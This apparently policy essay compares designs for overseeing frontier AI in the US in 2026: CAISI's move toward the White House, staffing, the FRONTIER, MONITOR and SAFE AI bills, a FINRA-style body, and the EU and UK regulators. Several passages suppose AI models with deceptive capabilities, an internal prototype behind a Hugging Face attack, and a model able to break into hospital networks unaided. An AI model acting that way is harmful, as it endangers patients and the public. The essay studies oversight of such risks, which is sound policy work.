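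In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

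Critics fear that political staff could change or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The second argument has some force, because a warning about a dangerous model is useless if it is held up in the Commerce Department for a week. Access to the president would also help if the centre needed several departments to act at once.

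There is no public evidence that the White House has altered a finding, but outsiders would have little chance of finding out while the centre publishes nothing. Congress could let the centre's officials advise the White House directly but require them to publish their results by a fixed date, with dangerous details removed. The White House would still get its early warning, and any change to the findings would be easier to detect.

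### Hiring people whom developers also want

Even a well-funded tester has to compete for staff with the companies whose models it tests. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, while senior researchers at leading developers can earn more than $1 million, including shares. Some people will accept less for public service or for early access to many companies' models, so the government doesn't have to match that pay, but a very large gap makes these people hard to keep.

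The Federation of American Scientists recommends faster hiring, retention bonuses and special pay scales for senior scientists, which reach about $228,000. Congress could go further and exempt CAISI from the usual pay limits, as it has done for several financial regulators. Paying 100 specialists an extra $200,000 each would cost $20 million a year, which is twice CAISI's current budget but would be a fifth of a $100 million budget.

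Higher pay would also make it fairer to restrict what staff do after they leave. If a specialist could earn $1 million a year at a developer, a one-year ban on working for any developer could cost them most of that, and many good candidates would refuse the job. A milder rule would only stop former officials from dealing with their old agency for a time, so they could still do research for a developer. Barkow thinks this should not be too burdensome in most cases, but warns that such limits reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer without removing it.

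Recruits from developers have a further conflict of interest if they still own shares in their former employer. Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Recruits might therefore be barred from testing the models they know best.

Secondments, in which an employer lends someone for a fixed period, avoid some of these problems. A 1970 law lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and certain non-profits for up to two years, extendable to four. The lender can keep paying the salary, so the federal pay limit matters less. The law doesn't cover employees of private developers, which is probably better because an engineer on loan from a developer would see competitors' secrets and then return to the old job.

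Some tests, such as those that use secret information about nuclear weapons, also require security clearances. A top-secret clearance often takes more than six months and is normally open only to US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers working in the United States. If a university researcher joins for two years and waits eight months for a clearance, they can't do classified work for a third of the secondment.

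The government could reduce this delay by clearing a reserve of outside researchers before it needs them. It could also borrow staff from the Energy Department's laboratories, where many scientists already have clearances. People without clearances could do much of the other testing. The reserve should include some researchers who don't work on the government's tests, because an outside reviewer needs a clearance to check a classified result.

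## Designs for an AI agency compared

People who design an AI agency usually start from an existing agency, and their choice shapes much of the design. Someone who starts from the NRC will probably propose licences, while someone who starts from FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers, will probably propose a regulator that the industry pays for.

### Which agencies are fair comparisons

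To avoid picking a precedent to support a conclusion already reached, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, searched all US federal agencies for useful cases. It considered each agency's expertise, use of risk assessment and need to analyse uncertain phenomena. The NRC does well on all three. The NTSB has the expertise but mostly starts work after a crash. AI developers have taken up FINRA most eagerly as a precedent, but the search could not have included it because it is not a federal agency.

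Hatz, who reviewed 43 works on nuclear lessons for AI, accepts that the two technologies differ greatly but argues that comparing them can still help researchers analyse a problem, warn them about approaches that failed and make radical proposals easier to consider. The warnings probably transfer best. The Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promoting and regulating reactors did not depend on nuclear technology, so an agency that both promoted and regulated AI could fail in the same way.

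*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that federal agencies publish a scale of hazard levels for AI within six months, with required safeguards at each level. The scale would resemble the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories. Independent examiners would also work inside the developers, an idea taken from bank and nuclear oversight.

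Developers would then know in advance what each level required. But an AI model's level would depend on capability evaluations, which can go out of date within months, whereas the nuclear categories depend mainly on how much radioactive material a building holds, which its operator can measure.

### The White House's voluntary system

The Trump administration already has its own system, which began with the June request for early access to some models. A further White House executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), followed in September. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Because the arrangement rests on a voluntary accord, a developer that misses the deadline will breach the accord without breaking the law.

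The administration's current approach may be less voluntary than it sounds. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise it, which suggests that developers don't feel free to release a model if the White House objects. This is plausible because the government is a large customer and can put pressure on a company in many other ways.

The system's main advantage is speed, since the White House can set a deadline without waiting for Congress. However, a company that gives in to an informal request has no order to challenge in court, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treated two developers alike. A later president could also drop the system in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI.

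Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other safety and consumer groups told Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow. OpenAI, for example, limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The groups want the government to write binding safety standards and require independent audits.

It isn't obvious who should do the audits. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about an AI catastrophe. An evaluator who expects a catastrophe may read an ambiguous result as dangerous, while one who wants the developer's business next year may read it as safe. Requiring auditors to publish their methods would help with both problems, because other experts could then repeat the less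 sensitive tests.

### A FINRA for AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, then required for releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

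Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release.

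A private body could pay salaries closer to what AI developers pay and change its tests without federal rulemaking. Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think this form could be reasonable but have doubts about the details. One of them was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and another was NIST's chief AI adviser.

Their first doubt is about money. They compare an industry-funded evaluator with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost much of the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. A company that can choose its rater can also shop around. Suppose three auditors each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their mistakes are independent. If a developer can consult all three and publish only the report it likes best, the chance that at least one of them misses the ability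 is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

A single standards body would prevent this kind of shopping, though it would still depend on its members for money. Developers are hiring auditors to meet the White House's deadline, and those auditors are more exposed to the problem.

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work to reduce the conflict. Only money from outside the industry could pay for defining what counts as "safe" or "tested". Developers would fund shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as RAND, would run the evaluations. Developers would also have to commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. This commitment is a better protection than giving public members a majority on the board, because a board can't evaluate models without access to them.

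The second doubt is about measurement. Nobody has a settled method for assessing frontier models, so the three authors propose certifying a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of a model on a single date. This suits models that change after release, but a company can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model, much as Japan's old nuclear regulator followed its procedures before Fukushima.

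Some of the body's findings would also be state secrets, which FINRA has never held, and its early access to every leading model would make it an obvious target for foreign spies. The proposal calls for rules, in place from the first day, that specify which results are public, which go only to the developer and which are classified, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set a limit.

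### How self-regulation became federal regulation

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that an AI version of FINRA would stay private for long. Under a 1934 law, American stock exchanges largely governed themselves while the SEC held its powers in reserve. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the 1930s, compared those powers to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. The exchanges didn't always regulate well, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over their rules and disciplinary decisions. FINRA now works under close federal supervision.

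Cato expects the same to happen with AI, partly for constitutional reasons. If the law requires a certificate to release a model, a private body that refuses one is using government power over a company that may have spent billions of dollars on development. Courts generally allow private bodies to help regulate only while public officials keep the final say. Congress would therefore have to add federal review and appeals, which would slow the process even though speed was a main reason for choosing a private body.

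Cato's alternative is a network of smaller private evaluators, each under an agency that already has expertise in its subject. A cybersecurity evaluator might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and a biology evaluator to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Commerce Department's testing centre would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for the tests. Private evaluators could test, audit and recommend, but only a federal agency could block a release or fine a developer. The law would also set deadlines for the agency's reviews and name a court to hear appeals.

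Matching the amount of legal process to the seriousness of the decision is sensible whatever form the regulator takes. The division by subject is less convincing. It would suit a model built only for biology, but a frontier model has all these abilities and would need to pass several reviews. No agency is obviously responsible for loss of control, so it would probably fall to the testing centre anyway. Cato acknowledges that developers might also look for the most lenient evaluator, as American banks once did with their regulators.

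### Three bills in Congress

All three main bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mostly in how much the government itself would have to do.

The FRONTIER Act would give an AI agency the least to do. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version in July 2026. It grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages that critics had attacked for overriding state laws. The July bill would still have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which praised the bill. Trahan's later revision would not override stronger state laws, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. Under the revision,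 independent verification organisations would check developers, and the federal government would set no binding safety standards.

According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any substantial later modification. A developer with 30,000 chips, each carrying out an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach that number in about 96 days. This kind of threshold is easy to check and spares small companies. But it measures the computation used in training rather than what the model can do, so a developer that finds a more efficient way to train could produce an equally dangerous model below the threshold.

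The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is the closest of the three to the NRC's licensing system because it would require approval before any advanced model could be released. Independent verification organisations would still do the testing. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and said the law should require all AI companies to have them.

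The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test each model before the developer used it internally and before its release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also make incident reporting compulsory and impose civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

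It is also the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. The Commerce Department's testing centre could require developers to state and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into them. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this power would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

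Limits on resources would be easier to enforce than limits on capability, since inspectors can count chips. But they would be less exact. Suppose the centre let a developer triple its computing power each year, and better methods also tripled what the developer got from each chip. The developer's effective computing power would then grow ninefold. A limit on capability avoids this problem but depends on tests that evaluators don't yet trust.

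The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills. Democrats will then control Congress, but any bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### The European and British bodies

The EU has the strongest AI regulator now operating. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and fine the developer. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, but it does not approve models before release.

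The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer in the earlier example would exceed that threshold in about ten days. The EU Act therefore covers many more models than the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have. The AI Office must also encourage European AI, so it combines promotion with regulation, much as the US Commerce Department would.

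Britain made nearly the opposite choice. Its AI Security Institute has far more money and staff than its American counterpart but can't force a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. The institute has built up expertise first, and Parliament could give it powers later. Until then, it has to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports signs of agreement among American states and foreign governments that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. There is much less agreement about what a government should be able to do if a framework is poor.

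| Design | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Who pays for the tests | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House system | The Commerce Department's testing centre, security agencies and auditors hired by developers | Nobody by law, though developers may feel unable to refuse a request | Taxpayers and developers | Now; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| FINRA-style body | The body itself | Nobody at first; later, taking part would be a condition of US release | Developers | Voluntary first, then compulsory |
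| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government | Probably developers | If Congress passes it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval | Probably developers | If Congress passes it |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | The commerce secretary | Probably taxpayers, unless Congress adds a fee | Emergency orders almost at once; most of the rest after 18 months |
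| EU AI Office | Developers, with checks by the office or its experts | The European Commission, for the EU market | Developers, and the EU budget for official checks | Enforcement since August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | Nobody | Taxpayers | Now, by agreement with developers |

Developers must send incident reports to the AI Office in Europe but only to certain states in America. A federal reporting duty would give one office a nationwide view of incidents, which no state has.

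### A dangerous result 30 days before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June. On 2 May the developer's own tests show that the model can break into hospital networks without human help.

Under the FINRA-style plan, the developer would have to submit the model at about this point. During the voluntary phase, the body could confirm the result and advise a delay, but the developer could still go ahead on 1 June. Once the system became compulsory, the developer would have to complete the review first. If testing took 20 days and a federal agency then needed 10 more to confirm a decision to block, the month would be over before the developer had fixed anything. Sharing its own result on the first day would save the developer time, but would also give the body a reason to refuse.

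Under the revised FRONTIER Act, a verification organisation would examine the model. Without a binding federal standard, it would presumably judge the developer largely by the developer's own safety framework. If the developer had committed in that framework to withholding a model that can attack hospitals, the release would clearly break the commitment, but a vague framework would give the organisation less to judge by. The government could still block the model, but only if it found out in time.

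Incident reporting might not help with that. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026) begins its definition of a "critical safety incident" with unauthorised access, tampering and theft, and a worrying test result is none of these. The bill would work better in this case if auditors had to tell the government about a dangerous capability within a day or two, even if nothing had gone wrong.

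Under the MONITOR Act, the developer couldn't release the model on 1 June without approval, so if the reviewers needed until August, it would have to wait. This would give the developer a strong reason to provide good evidence early. It might also give the developer a reason not to run tests that could produce alarming results, unless the law said which tests it had to run.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would probably already have known, because they would have tested the model before the developer's own staff could use it, perhaps months before 2 May. Testing that early matters because the model that did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype with no release date, so a regulator that looks at a model only 30 days before release would have missed it. During the Act's first 18 months, though, the commerce secretary would have few powers beyond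 the emergency order, which the sponsors intend for a "serious and immediate danger". A capability that nobody has used yet might not qualify.

These differences matter most when the regulator falls behind. Suppose developers submit ten models a year and reviewers can finish only six within 30 days. The other four come out late if developers need approval, or without a full review if developers can release unless the government objects. The delay does users some harm, but that harm is limited and visible. An unreviewed model will usually do no harm, but occasionally one may do a great deal.

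The case for requiring approval is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because the review before release is then the last chance to prevent harm at the source. Congress could require approval for these releases even if it chose a less strict system for everything else.

### Who would do the work

The power to block a model's release is of little use if nobody has time to examine the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a rule requiring tests before release constrains developers only as far as the testing centre has the capacity to carry out the tests. If the SAFE AI Act put ten evaluators in each of five developers, that would take 50 people, more than the centre's present budget could pay for.

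Private verification organisations need the same specialists, so using them only shifts the hiring problem to the private sector. The institute notes that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from scratch. This seems right for the most dangerous capabilities, where evaluators also need secret information. Private auditors make more sense for routine work, such as checking that a developer has followed its own procedures, which will increase as the number of developers grows.

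### Would developers capture the agency?

Some critics think the leading developers want regulation because it would hurt their rivals. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture".

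This complaint makes economic sense. If complying with the rules costs $50 million a year, that is 0.25% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in sales but 25% for one with $200 million. The larger company may be willing to pay that to keep the smaller one out. Applying the rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations largely solves this problem, because a typical start-up cannot afford to train one. But the threshold has to rise as computing gets cheaper, or the rules will gradually cover smaller companies too.

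Developers' recent lobbying points to a different kind of capture, in which they seek rules that require little of them. OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and that bill is now the least prescriptive of the three. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

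A company's support for a bill is poor evidence of whether the bill is good or self-serving, since companies can support both kinds. A better test is who writes the standards and whether a competitor or a member of the public can challenge them. The SAFE AI Act does better on that test than a body funded by its own members, because the government sets the standards. It still needs a safeguard against a slower kind of capture, in which evaluators who spend years inside a company come to see its problems as the company does. The NRC addresses this by limiting how long its resident inspectors stay at one plant, and an AI agency could also rotate its evaluators.

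### Is 18 months too long?

Hashim and colleagues think the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act is how long it would take to come into effect. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, most of it would take effect on 1 September 2028. By then developers could have released several more generations of models, and the capabilities that worry Congress today might be available in models that anyone can download.

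Eighteen months is quick by the usual standards of regulation. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models didn't begin until August 2025, and the AI Office couldn't enforce them until August 2026. A new regulator has to hire people, get some of them security clearances and write standards that will survive in court. If it starts testing models before it can test them properly, it may approve dangerous ones and give the public false confidence in them.

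Some duties don't need this preparation. Developers in California already have to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents, so a federal law could require both within a few weeks. It could also require developers to keep records of their tests from the day it was signed. Evaluators could start with the five or so largest developers and the most serious dangers. The November proposal for AI hazard levels allows six months to produce the scale. That deadline is ambitious, but the scale would at least give the regulator something to test against while it wrote fuller rules.

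The regulator's standards could also expire on a fixed date unless it renews them, so that early mistakes would do less lasting damage. Nguyen and colleagues similarly advise any new body to openly call its first evaluations provisional.

### What the designs leave out

All of these designs include testing, the nearest equivalent to hazard mapping. But the tests mostly measure the models, not the hospitals, banks and power companies that a model might damage. Someone else would have to find out which of those institutions were exposed and badly protected.

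The designs differ most in regulation at the source. The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts and the EU's AI Office all include a strong form of it. The FRONTIER Act includes the power to block but no binding standards. The FINRA-style body would regulate at the source only in its second phase, the White House relies on persuasion, and Britain's institute has no such role.

None of the designs appears to require developers to carry insurance. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would give them a reason to buy it, but a developer with too little money to pay for a disaster could go without. Congress could require insurance, as it did for owners of nuclear reactors.

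Response coordination is nearly as neglected. An emergency order can stop a model on its developer's computers, but someone would still have to warn hospitals, find copies running elsewhere and decide which cloud company should act first. The Commerce Department has little experience with this work. FEMA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have more, and a bill could put one of them in charge and require it to rehearse with the developers.

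The designs that require incident reports would collect some of the facts an investigator needs, but none appears to create an independent investigator like the NTSB. This gap would matter most under the MONITOR Act, because after a disaster the regulator would be investigating a model it had approved. Sending every serious incident report to a separate board as well as the regulator would cost little, and the board could decide for itself which cases to examine.
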